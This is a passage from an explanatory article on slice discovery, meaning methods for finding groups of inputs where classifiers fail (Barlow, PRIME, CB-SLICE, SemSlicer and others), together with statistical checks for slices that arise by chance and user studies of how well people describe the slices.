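2. Group these mistakes with k-means, using their attributes as coordinates.
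3. For each group, train a logistic regression to separate its mistakes from all the images the model got right. An L1 penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so only a few attributes remain.
4. Replace each attribute value with the share of images in the group that have the same value, and repeat until the groups settle. This favours attributes that most of the group shares.

The attributes left at the end describe the group. One group of faces was described as "not male, blonde hair, pointy nose, high cheekbones". The method still clusters mistakes, but by named attributes. In a second version, Bansal and colleagues divide each group again, which produces a tree of conditions.

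They tested the sheets on 2,400 photographs of 60 public figures and 1,887 photographs of 37 animal species. The test was whether a sheet could predict which images the model would get wrong. They scored this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a method flags most of the failures and few other images. The automatic version inferred the attributes with pre-trained predictors and combined several sheets:

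| Method of predicting failures | Faces | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| The classifier's own confidence | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Specification sheets | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The sheets did slightly better than the classifier's confidence on faces and tied with it on animals. A person cannot easily combine several sheets, so Bansal and colleagues also simulated someone who uses one sheet and sees every attribute correctly. This simulated person scored 0.55 on faces and 0.71 on animals, both lower than the scores for the classifier's confidence. A sheet that a person can read is therefore a poor way to predict failures on individual images. Unlike a confidence score, though, it describes the failures, which helps a developer decide which photographs to collect.

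### Attributes from crowds and from robust networks

Labelling every image by hand is expensive. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz introduced Pandora in 2018 to share the work between people and machines. According to *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021), Pandora uses clusters of data that people and machines have described, and derives a decision tree that shows which features go together with errors. The paper adds that Pandora depends on its clustering algorithm to find meaningful groups.

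In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues removed crowd workers from the labelling step. Their method, Barlow, takes its attributes from a *robust* network, one trained so that small, deliberate changes to an image don't change its output. The late-layer features of such networks are easier to visualise than those of ordinary networks. Barlow uses the robust network only to describe the images, so the model under investigation can be a different one.

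Barlow examines one class at a time. It picks the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the model is wrong and trains a decision tree with at most three levels to predict the errors. A person then interprets each feature in the tree by looking at the images that activate it most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and versions of the images altered to strengthen the feature.

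In one example, a standard ImageNet classifier mislabelled 30.9% of the purses. One feature appeared to respond to buckles, and the error rate was 41.8% among purses where this feature was weak. These made up about 47% of the purses but 64% of the errors. Another tree covered images that the classifier had labelled as Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog. The classifier was wrong on 20.9% of these images overall, but on 31.8% of those with little sign of a dog collar. The images in both slices lack something, like the X-rays without drains, and a weak feature can express this directly.

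Singla and colleagues looked for such patterns in all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They counted a branch of the tree as useful if its error rate was more than 10 percentage points above the class's error rate and it contained over a fifth of the class's errors. For the standard classifier, at least 60% of classes had a useful branch under most settings. Only 21% did when the tree had a single split and images were grouped by predicted class. These figures come from images the classifier had trained on, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class.

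People still have to name the features. Singla and colleagues showed 1,200 visualisations to online workers, who rated more than 800 of them above the midpoint for both ease of description and confidence. The researchers also asked 14 machine-learning practitioners to examine two classes each, and ten could describe the features for both. The other four struggled with one class, in some cases because a single feature mixed two things, such as sky and wires.

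### Tags from vision models

Vision models can now supply attributes that already have names. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2024), in *PRIME*, use a model that lists tags for an image, such as "grass", "zoo" and "walking". They collect the tags that occur often enough in a class and check every combination of up to four. Let *A* be the model's accuracy on the whole class and *A(T)* its accuracy on images that have every tag in the set *T*. The set is a failure mode if enough images have all its tags and

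$$A(T)\le A-a\qquad\text{and}\qquad A(T\setminus t)\ge A(T)+b\quad\text{for every tag } t\in T.$$

The first condition requires a large drop in accuracy, such as 30 points. The second requires that removing any one tag leaves an easier group. The required difference *b* is 10 points for pairs, 5 for triples and 2.5 for sets of four.

For the class "ape", the search returned the tags "black", "branch" and "hang". Accuracy was 86.2% on all apes but 41.9% on images with all three tags, and 41.2% on images with these tags that Rezaei and colleagues had not used in the search. Accuracy was between 55% and 56% on images selected by two of the tags, and between 69% and 73% on images selected by one. A method that searched only single tags would therefore have underestimated the failure.

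On the whole dataset of 88,400 images in 17 classes of living things, the search took less than five minutes and returned 132 failure modes. About 86% of them lowered accuracy by at least 25 points on unseen images. This is fairly good evidence that most of the combinations reflect real weaknesses, though some of the drops were smaller on unseen images than the 30 points the search required.

A tag may not describe the object being classified. The classifier recognised 82.0% of foxes but only 35.3% of those tagged "zoo" and "white", and "white" could refer to the fox or to something else in the picture. Rezaei and colleagues therefore leave the tags as a list, because turning them into sentences might attach "white" to the fox.

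HiBug (2023) and HiBug2 (2025), both by Chen and colleagues, also infer attributes before searching for high-error combinations. According to Konforti and colleagues, HiBug2 uses a vision-language model to label the attributes, then checks combinations of up to three attributes and keeps those on which accuracy is below the dataset's average.

### Do nearby images share attributes?

Rezaei and colleagues reversed the usual order because they doubted that closeness in an embedding means that images share nameable attributes. To test this, they took the CLIP embeddings of CelebA faces, each of which has labels for 40 attributes, and compared the distances between pairs:

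| Attributes in common | Average distance | Chance of being further apart than a random pair |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | 9.49 | 50% |
| At least 3 | 9.23 | 42% |
| At least 5 | 8.89 | 34% |
| At least 7 | 8.32 | 25% |

The last column falls slowly. It would fall towards zero if the embedding reflected shared attributes perfectly, but a quarter of the time, two faces with seven or more attributes in common are further apart than two picked at random. A cluster drawn around some of these faces would therefore leave out others and include unrelated ones.

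Rezaei and colleagues also found that the nearest neighbours of individual images had far fewer attributes in common than groups of the same size selected by their attributes. This comparison favours attribute search, which can pick whichever images share the most attributes, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret.

Neither test rules out useful clusters, because an error slice needs only one shared attribute that matters for the errors, and methods such as Domino use the errors as well as the distances. But the results help explain why descriptions of clusters are often inaccurate. When Rezaei and colleagues ran Domino on the fox images, its descriptions included a plausible one, "a photo of a coyote", and an implausible one, "a photo of the titanic sinking". They had adjusted Domino to return about as many groups as PRIME, so these may not be its best results.

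### CB-SLICE

In PRIME and HiBug2, the attributes come from outside the model under investigation, so the model may never have used them, even if its errors coincide with them. CB-SLICE, by Konforti and colleagues, avoids this problem by working on *concept bottleneck models*. These models first predict named attributes, called concepts, from the image, then predict the label from those attributes alone. A developer can change an attribute before the model predicts the label, which is called an *intervention*, and see how the label changes.

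CB-SLICE first selects the attributes with the most influence on the model's mistakes. Let *cᵢ* be the probability that the first stage assigns to attribute *i*, *ŷ* the predicted probabilities of the labels, and *ŷ(i = 1)* and *ŷ(i = 0)* the predictions after setting the attribute to "present" or "absent". The score is

$$T_i=(1-c_i)\,D\bigl(\hat y(i{=}0)\,\|\,\hat y\bigr)+c_i\,D\bigl(\hat y(i{=}1)\,\|\,\hat y\bigr),$$

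where *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ that is zero if they are identical. CB-SLICE averages the score over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring attributes per class.

Suppose a bottleneck model misses a collapsed lung in an untreated patient, giving "drain" a probability of 10% and "pneumothorax" a probability of 20%. The second stage in Konforti and colleagues' models receives only a yes or no for each attribute. It already receives "absent" for the drain, so setting "drain" to "absent" changes nothing and adds zero to the score. If setting it to "present" raises the probability of pneumothorax to 90%, the divergence is 1.15 and the score is 0.1 × 1.15 = 0.115. An attribute that the second stage ignores scores zero. The intervention measures the effect of adding a drain that is not in the picture,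 which LIME could not do.

The score also underweights attributes about which the model is confidently wrong, because it weights each intervention by the model's probability for it. If the model gave "drain" a probability of 40%, the score in the example would be four times as high, although the model's answer would be the same.

Next, CB-SLICE clusters the misclassified images. The coordinates are the logits of the selected attributes, log(*c*/(1 − *c*)), which spread out the probabilities near 0 and 1 and roughly follow a bell curve. It fits a Gaussian mixture to these coordinates while training two simple classifiers to predict an image's attributes from its cluster membership. One predicts the true attributes and the other predicts the first stage's answers:

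$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{mixture}}+\lambda\,(\mathcal L_{\text{true}}+\mathcal L_{\text{predicted}}).$$

The two extra terms help group images where the model makes the same mistakes about the same attributes. Without them, two groups could have similar predicted attributes even though the predictions were right in one group and wrong in the other.

To describe a slice, CB-SLICE changes each attribute again and measures how much this affects the image's membership in the slice. The attributes with the largest effect become keywords, each marked as present or absent and as correctly or wrongly predicted.

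These marks distinguish errors in predicting attributes from errors in using correctly predicted ones. In one slice, the model mistook landbirds for waterbirds because it had wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, but without the marks a developer might have blamed the water in the background. In another test, where models had to add two handwritten digits, one slice contained pairs of twos. The first stage read both digits correctly, but the second stage gave the wrong sum because it had seen only 25 such pairs in training, compared with 250 of most other pairs.

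### How CB-SLICE compares with other methods

Konforti and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, each with two known error slices. Waterbirds and CelebA have appeared before. MetaShift contains cats that are mostly indoors and dogs that are mostly outdoors, and MNIST-Sum is the digit task. For bottleneck models whose two stages were trained one after the other, the precision-at-10 scores were:

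| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE led on three datasets and roughly tied with GEORGE on MetaShift. Its slices were also purer. On Waterbirds, 70% of all the images in its matching slices belonged to the true slices, compared with 17% for Domino and 25% for HiBug2.

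The comparison gives CB-SLICE several advantages. It forms slices using labels for the true attributes, including those that define the failures, such as the background in Waterbirds. Domino, GEORGE and Spotlight receive no such labels. Konforti and colleagues also chose Domino's number of clusters by silhouette score, which gave between 2 and 14 clusters instead of the usual 25, so Domino had fewer chances to match a true slice.

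HiBug2 received the true attributes, so its scores don't show how well it works with attributes inferred by a vision-language model. But the researchers ran its search on all classes together because slices within single classes were too small to score, which may have lowered its scores. A slice such as "lake in the background" then includes waterbirds, which the model usually classifies correctly, along with the misclassified landbirds.

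The larger limitation is that CB-SLICE needs a concept bottleneck model, which requires attribute labels to train. Konforti and colleagues used 116 attributes for Waterbirds and 39 for CelebA, and they acknowledge that the method may work less well if the labels are noisy or incomplete. A developer with an ordinary network could train a bottleneck model on the same data, but that model may fail in different ways. An ordinary network classified 75.0% of waterbirds on land correctly, compared with 47.7% and 63.6% for bottleneck models trained in two different ways. For cats outdoors, the figures were 68.0% for the ordinary network and 56.0% and 38.0% for the bottleneck models. CB-SLICE can therefore explain the bottleneck model's errors accurately but misrepresent the ordinary network's.

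### When the attribute labels are wrong

Every method that infers attributes makes some mistakes about them, and these mistakes affect the measured gap. Suppose a second network labels the 1,000 collapsed lungs from the constructed example. It detects a missing drain with a sensitivity of 80%, so it labels 160 of the 200 untreated patients "no drain". Its specificity is 90%, so it also gives that label to 80 of the 800 patients who do have drains. If its mistakes are independent of the pneumothorax model's, the miss rates within each true group stay at 45% and 5%:

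| Inferred label | X-rays | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No drain" | 240 | 72 + 4 = 76 | 32% |
| "Drain" | 760 | 18 + 36 = 54 | 7% |

The true gap of 40 points shrinks to about 25. In general,

$$\text{measured gap}=(q_1+q_0-1)\times\text{true gap},$$

where *q*₁ is the share of "no drain" labels that are correct and *q*₀ the share of "drain" labels that are correct. Here they are 67% and 95%, so the measured gap is 61% of the true one.

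The loss is much greater for rarer slices. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients lacked a drain, the same detector would correctly label 16 of them "no drain" but would also give that label to 98 patients who had one. Only 14% of the "no drain" labels would be right, and the measured gap would be about 5 points, which most searches would discard.

Tagging errors compound when a search combines attributes. If a tagging model detects each of three attributes 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it detects all three in only 51% of the images that have them.

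Independent mistakes always shrink the measured gap. But two networks often make mistakes on the same images, and the gap can then shrink or widen. Suppose that when an X-ray is blurred, the detector defaults to the more common answer, "drain", and the pneumothorax model misses the collapsed lung. The 40 untreated patients whom the detector mislabels might then all be among the 90 whom the model misses. The model would miss only 54 of the 240 patients labelled "no drain" (22.5%) and 76 of the other 760 (10%), so the measured gap would be 12.5 points.

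The gap grows if both networks recognise drains by the same cues. Some drains are faint, and others resemble other objects, such as a wire on the patient's chest. In the extreme case, the detector labels all 130 missed patients "no drain". The miss rate is then 54% among X-rays with that label and zero among the rest, so the measured gap is 54 points, which is larger than the true gap. The slice does have a higher miss rate, but it consists of X-rays in which the networks detect no drain, whether or not one is present.

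When the detector and the model make mistakes on the same images, they can even create a high-error slice where the attribute makes no difference to the error rate. Suppose the model misses 13% of patients whether or not they have a drain. The detector mislabels 80 patients with drains because their X-rays are blurred, and the model misses all 80 for the same reason. The measured gap in miss rates would be about 38 points. A developer might then collect more X-rays of untreated patients when the problem is blur. Checking a random sample of the detector's labels by hand would reveal the mistakes, as long as the sample includes both images the model got right and images it got wrong.

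### When the attribute is missing from the vocabulary

Like Domino's list of phrases, a list of attributes can lack the one that explains the errors, in which case the search returns a correlated attribute or nothing. Suppose the vocabulary for the 1,000 X-rays lacks "drain" but includes "patient standing". If 160 of the 200 untreated patients were standing, compared with 200 of the 800 treated ones, the model would miss 82 of the 360 standing patients (23%) and 48 of the other 640 (7.5%). The search would find a gap of 15 points for standing patients, and the developer might look for a cause in their posture. If equal shares of treated and untreated patients were standing, the search would find no gap.

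How often this is likely to happen depends on where the attributes come from. PRIME's tagging model recognises many everyday objects, but Rezaei and colleagues expect it to work less well in specialised fields such as medical imaging. Barlow's features are limited to what the robust network has learned, though not to a list of words. CB-SLICE has to express every slice in concepts that someone chose before training.

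Cabrera and colleagues propose asking people who encounter a model's failures to write a sentence about why they think it went wrong on a particular input. A tool called Deblinder then places similar sentences near each other on a map. A developer looks for recurring themes, turns them into hypotheses, and tests each one by altering images or finding more examples. Users can describe attributes the developer never thought to list, or conditions missing from the test data. In early trials, short tags were too limited to capture actions or complicated scenes.

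Cabrera and colleagues tried this on a model that detects eyeglasses with over 99% accuracy. Ten practitioners in their study found consistent failures, and retraining the model on more images of those kinds improved it. The approach works only if users understand the input and can see that the output is wrong, as when a passport kiosk misjudges whether a traveller is wearing glasses. It would not work for patients looking at X-rays, because they cannot tell when a model has missed a collapsed lung.

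## Checking whether a discovered slice is real

A slice discovery method returns its worst groups whether or not the model has a systematic problem with them. Even if a model's errors were random, some groups would contain more of them than others, and the method would rank those groups first. A developer who trusts the ranking might collect thousands of new images to fix a problem that does not exist.

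### High error rates by chance

Suppose a model errs on 13% of inputs, as in the constructed X-ray example, but its errors have nothing to do with any attribute. Someone splits 1,000 inputs into 50 random groups of 20. A group needs at least six errors to reach an error rate of 30%, and the probability of that is

$$P(X\ge 6)=\sum_{k=6}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.13^{k}\,0.87^{20-k}\approx 0.037.$$

This is small for any one group. But if we treat the groups as independent, the probability that at least one of the 50 reaches 30% is

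$$1-(1-0.037)^{50}\approx 0.85.$$

The developer will therefore probably see a group with more than twice the average error rate, even though no real slice exists. Larger groups make this much less likely. With 50 inputs in each of the 50 groups, the probability falls to about 6%.

Real methods are more likely than random grouping to find high-error groups that arise by chance, because they search for errors. A clustering algorithm can shift its boundaries to include a few more errors, and an attribute search can compare tens of thousands of groups. If each of the 82,240 combinations of up to three attributes contained 20 inputs, about 3,000 would reach a 30% error rate by chance.

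### Fresh data and corrections for many comparisons

The simplest protection is to search for slices in one part of the data and measure their error rates in another. If a slice had a high error rate only by chance, its expected error rate on 20 fresh inputs is back to 13%.

Checking a slice on new inputs requires a rule that assigns them to the slice. Yu and colleagues define the task so that a method must return such a rule, a function that takes an input and its true label and returns 1 if the input belongs to the slice and 0 otherwise. The rule should not use the model's prediction on the new input. If a developer sorted new inputs by label and prediction, as Domino does when it forms its clusters, new mistakes would be assigned to the error cluster because they are mistakes, and the high error rate would reappear automatically.

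Fresh data do not remove chance altogether when a developer tests many slices. At the usual 5% significance level, 50 slices with nothing wrong produce up to 2.5 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.1%. A slice of 20 inputs then needs nine errors to pass instead of six, and many real slices fall short. The last two columns show how often a slice passes if its true error rate is 30% or 45%:

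| Test | Errors needed | True rate 30% | True rate 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 inputs, no correction | 6 | 58% | 94% |
| 20 inputs, corrected for 50 slices | 9 | 11% | 59% |
| 100 inputs, corrected for 50 slices | 25 | 89% | over 99% |

Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for testing small slices. If a dataset contains only 20 untreated patients and the developer uses half of them for the search, ten remain for the test. Even if the model's true miss rate on this slice is 45%, the slice would pass the corrected test only 26% of the time. Testing fewer slices improves the odds because it requires a weaker correction. If the developer tests only the five worst slices, the same slice passes about half the time.

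The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to subgroups on which a model may perform differently. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing is wrong with the group. The procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,\alpha.$$

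It then flags the *k* slices with the smallest p-values. With 50 slices and α = 5%, the limit is 0.1% for the smallest p-value and 1% for the tenth smallest. If ten slices have p-values just under 1%, the procedure flags all ten, while Bonferroni flags none. Its guarantee is weaker than Bonferroni's, since it only ensures that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged slices are false alarms. If no slice has a real problem, every flag is false, so the procedure then limits the chance of any false alarm, as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes.

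Slices often overlap, since "no drain" contains "no drain, taken at night". *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that the procedure still works for overlapping groups if the outcome is binary, such as right or wrong. It estimates p-values with the bootstrap, which draws many samples from the data with replacement and records how much each group's shortfall varies between them. But the proof holds only as the sample grows large, and the similar proof in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* assumes that no group makes up a vanishing share of the data, so these guarantees are least reliable for small slices.

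The choice of test also affects how many real problems an audit finds. In simulations with non-overlapping groups, the main test in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* detected more of the truly failing groups than a t-test did, and its advantage was larger for skewed data. A model's losses are often skewed, with many near zero and a few very high.

### Clusters that contain only the failures

A slice can pass all these tests and still mislead the person who describes it. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that returns only the misclassified 10% could convince a developer that the model fails on all pictures of zebras with people.

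In the constructed X-ray example, the model missed 40 of the 800 collapsed lungs with a drain. Suppose a method puts these 40 into one cluster. They all show a drain and the model missed every one, so the developer describes the cluster as "collapsed lungs with a drain". But the model does best on X-rays that fit this description. It detects the collapsed lung in 95% of them, compared with 87% of all collapsed lungs, so the performance gap is −8 points.

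More data would not correct this mistake. With ten times as many X-rays, the cluster would contain 400 misses and look more convincing. The mistake is generalizing from the cluster to the description, which also covers 760 correctly classified X-rays that the developer never saw. Discovery methods encourage this because they rank clusters by their errors, and leaving out correct predictions raises a cluster's error rate.

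User reports of failures have the same problem. Cabrera and colleagues point out that many users might blame clear frames when an eyeglass detector fails. The detector may still recognise clear frames as often as dark ones, but the reports wouldn't show this because users don't report its successes.

### Benchmarks with planted failures

Researchers can measure how often a method returns false slices only if they know every failure a model has. Plumb and colleagues therefore built SpotCheck, which generates simple pictures, and used it to create 100 test cases. Each had its own dataset and a network with one to three planted failures. A failure was a combination of five to seven features, such as the colour and texture of a square in the picture. The networks were about 99% accurate outside the planted failures and almost always wrong inside them.

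Each method could return up to ten slices per network. Plumb and colleagues counted a slice as false unless at least 80% of its images came from a single planted failure. 2% of PlaneSpot's slices were false, 3% of Barlow's, 7% of Domino's and 9% of Spotlight's. Barlow also found the fewest failures, 43%. The false-slice rates leave out networks on which a method found nothing.

These figures probably overstate how well the methods work. The networks made hardly any mistakes outside the planted failures, so the methods had few other errors to group by chance. A model that errs on 13% of ordinary inputs has far more errors that a method could group into false slices.

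Photographs are closer to real use, but they give researchers less control over which failures a network learns. Plumb and colleagues used COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, and tried to plant failures such as "elephants with people" by mislabelling those pictures during training. Only 65 of 90 networks learned all the intended failures, and the researchers excluded the rest. Networks with several planted failures were less likely to learn the narrow ones, so the remaining cases favoured methods that find broad failures well. The networks also had natural failures that nobody had listed. A method that found one would have received no credit, so Plumb and colleagues could not calculate a rate of false slices.

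A good score on planted failures is weak evidence about unknown ones for another reason. Researchers can plant a failure only if they have labels for the attributes that define it, so somebody has already thought of and named every failure in such a benchmark. Developers run slice discovery to find failures that nobody has thought of, and these may depend on attributes that are harder to see or describe.

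The range of planted failures is also narrow. Zhang and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mostly cover whole-image labels and simple misleading correlations, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, and omit failures that depend on how objects are arranged.

### A user study of natural failures

Plumb and colleagues suggested an evaluation that doesn't require a list of true failures. Researchers would show people the slices, ask them to describe where the model does badly, and measure the model's accuracy on new images that fit each description. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues carried out such a study in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). Earlier studies had mostly asked whether people could describe a slice, without checking whether the description was true of the model.

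Johnson and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects in COCO photographs and did not plant any failures. They chose five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and counted an error when the network missed the object. For each object, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four sets of randomly chosen errors, for 60 slices in total. The random sets represent a developer who just looks through some mistakes.

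The 15 participants were computer-science students with some experience of machine learning. Each viewed 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. They saw 40 random photographs of the object for context, then the top 20 images of each slice, with errors outlined in red. For each slice, they wrote one description, selected the images that fitted it and rated how difficult it was to write. Three participants saw each slice, and participants wrote 180 descriptions in total.

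To test a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by similarity to the description, then picked up to 40 that actually matched it. They compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on the photographs that matched it. For each of 44 descriptions, they found fewer than 15 suitable photographs, so they evaluated only the other 136. Of these, 70 (51%) were correct.

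| | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Standard error, in points | 6.8 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant (p = 0.0007). PlaneSpot's lead over random errors could easily be chance (p = 0.38), and Domino's lead over PlaneSpot narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). When Johnson and colleagues varied the 20-point threshold between 10 and 40 points, Domino remained significantly better than random errors. PlaneSpot was significantly better than random errors at only one of the seven thresholds.

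People who looked at 20 random errors found a real weakness 35% of the time, a baseline that matters when deciding whether to use these tools. Domino roughly doubled that rate, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on its slices were still wrong.

### Coherence and correctness

Participants found slices from Domino and PlaneSpot significantly easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions of these slices fitted more of the images. In this study, however, such coherence did not predict whether a description was correct, although researchers had often treated it as a sign that a slice is useful. For these slices, the rank correlation between the number of fitting images and correctness was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of these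 slices.

PlaneSpot's slices were as coherent as Domino's, but people who saw them were right about the model much less often. Johnson and colleagues suspect that discovery methods pick out the failed members of a coherent group, as in the zebra example. Participants may then describe the images accurately but draw a false conclusion about the model.

People also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. Two annotators judged whether descriptions were equivalent, and a pair counted as a match if either annotator thought it was. The annotators disagreed on 22 of the 48 matched pairs, so requiring both votes would have shown even less agreement among viewers.

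Disagreement can be useful, since three descriptions of one slice give a team three hypotheses to test. But it also means that one person's description of a cluster is a poor record of what the cluster contains.

### How far the study's figures can be trusted

The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers selected the test photographs. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first. The network recognised broccoli in 88% of the photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli" but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, comparing each description's photographs with the whole class. In another version, they also changed the ranking to favour photographs that resembled the full description more than the plain phrase.

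| Comparison | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Whole class | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Whole class, with the changed ranking | 89% | 67% | 48% |

The order of the three conditions stayed the same, and there was still no link between coherence and correctness. The individual rates are much less certain. Depending on the analysis, Domino's slices led to a correct description from about half to nine tenths of the time.

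Domino may also have had an advantage because its clusters come from CLIP's embedding, and the photographs for checking the descriptions were selected using CLIP too. The significance tests treat the descriptions as independent, but each participant wrote 12, and up to three of the tested descriptions came from the same slice. The p-values therefore probably understate the uncertainty.

The study used one network, and the participants were students looking at everyday objects. Radiologists might describe clusters of X-rays more accurately because they know what to look for, or less accurately because the relevant differences are subtle. Participants also had to give a single description per slice. In a pilot without this rule, they often combined two groups, such as giraffes in silhouette and giraffes beside a striped animal. Some slices may therefore contain two real failures, which participants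 in the final study could not report separately.

A newer user study, reported in *HiBug2* (2025), does not settle these questions. Four practitioners compared HiBug2 with its predecessor, and all four preferred HiBug2 for coherence, coverage, insight and overall experience. "Insight" covered whether the attributes matched the participants' expectations of where a model would fail. A slice can match those expectations even if the model does not actually fail on it, and the study did not check the slices against new images.

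### Collecting every input that fits

To test a description properly, a developer needs the inputs that fit it, including those the model gets right. For text, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, automate this with a tool called SemSlicer. Their example is a classifier that detects toxic comments. A developer has seen it flag several harmless comments about Muslims and wants to know whether this is a pattern. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey, so SemSlicer has a language model read every comment:

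1. It turns the description into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the text related to Muslim?", which the developer can edit.
2. It can add eight example texts with answers from a stronger model (GPT-4 Turbo in the experiments).
3. A smaller, cheaper model (Flan-T5-XXL) answers the question for every text in the dataset.
4. The texts with the answer "yes" form the slice, and the developer measures the classifier's accuracy on them.

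Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices that were already labeled in four datasets. They used the F1 score to measure how well the tool's slices matched those labels. F1 combines precision (the share of selected texts that belong to the slice) and recall (the share of the slice that the tool selects). The best version averaged 75.9% but needed a person to write and edit the questions. The best fully automatic version averaged 71.6%.

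The averages combine very different scores. The automatic version scored 97.0% for book reviews on Amazon but only 29.8% for online comments about men. Some of the apparent errors were in the reference labels. Yang and colleagues inspected 40 comments that, according to those labels, SemSlicer had wrongly included in four of its least precise slices. They judged that 16 were real errors but that the other 24 did belong there. Among those 24 were comments that crowd workers had overlooked because they referred to Christianity only through words such as "church" or "scripture".

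These errors change the measured accuracy of a slice, as errors in inferred attributes do. On a collection of online comments, the toxicity classifier's accuracy was 93.5% overall and 82.8% on comments labelled as concerning homosexuality. On SemSlicer's version of that slice, its accuracy was 87.8%, which shrank the gap by nearly half.

SemSlicer was nevertheless good at detecting weak slices. Yang and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, to decide whether accuracy on a slice was significantly lower than on the whole dataset. Seven of the 26 slices were weak according to the original labels. The automatic version found all seven and wrongly flagged one other, a slice about gay people in a hate-speech dataset. The model's accuracy on that slice was slightly above average (70.6% compared with 69.4%), but SemSlicer's labelling errors made it appear to be 63.8%.

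Labelling 6,000 comments for one slice cost about $1.70 with the automatic version, compared with an estimated $432 for crowd workers. At $1.70 per slice, a developer can afford to test every description that slice discovery suggests.

A description can also match texts its author didn't intend. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and received many that only contained words such as "she". The researcher wanted texts about power imbalances between men and women, and reworded the request. Rewording is sensible, but each new wording is another comparison. If a developer keeps rewording a description until the error rate looks high, the final version should be tested on data that wasn't used in the rewording.

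Tools for images have a similar weakness. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes AdaVision, which uses CLIP to search LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for images that fit a description. The user marks whether the model is right on a few of them, and the tool uses the answers to steer the next search towards errors. In the paper's user studies, the resulting groups had failure rates two to three times higher than groups from automatic clustering. But because the search steers towards errors, the collected images can't be used to estimate how often the model fails on everything that fits the original description.

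*VISLIX* (2025) contains a small example of the same difficulty. An expert examining a car detector searched for cars in snow, then adjusted how closely images had to match so that the slice included five false detections and eight missed cars. The detector's recall on this slice was 0.27, which implies that it found three of 11 cars. With so few cars, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 61%, even if the expert had not adjusted the slice to include errors. To find out whether snow is a problem for the detector, the expert would have to choose the search and the match threshold first, then count the errors on new pictures of cars in snow.

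## What the two approaches show about the same failures

A confirmed error slice, such as cars in snow, shows a developer the conditions under which a model fails, but not which parts of a picture led to the wrong answer. LIME marks those parts in one picture, but does not show how many other pictures the model fails on in the same way. Some methods combine the two approaches. HUDD groups errors by their *heatmaps*, which show an attribution score for every pixel or neuron. Conceptual counterfactual explanations use named attributes to explain a single mistake.

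| | Raw features | Inferred attributes |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | LIME: which parts of this X-ray raised or lowered the score? | Conceptual counterfactuals: which attribute would have to change for the model to get this X-ray right? |
| Many errors | HUDD: which errors have similar heatmaps? | PRIME: which combinations of attributes have a high error rate? |

Two methods can give different explanations for the same failure without either being wrong, because they are used to answer different questions. The most informative comparisons come from researchers who ran several methods on the same errors, or who deliberately introduced the cause of the errors.

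### Heatmaps and feature maps for the same errors

In *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2023) ran LIME, integrated gradients and feature maps on the same misclassified inputs. A feature map is a grid with one axis per attribute. For handwritten digits, the attributes were brightness, slant and the size of the gaps between strokes. For film reviews, they were the numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs. Each axis has five intervals, so each input falls into a cell with others that have similar attributes. Experts defined these attributes by hand, so the study does not test attributes that a network learned or a vision-language model inferred.

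The inputs were 250 images of the digit 5 that a classifier misread and 250 positive reviews that another classifier labelled negative. The digit classifier misread only 11 fives in the test set, so the researchers used software to generate the other 239.

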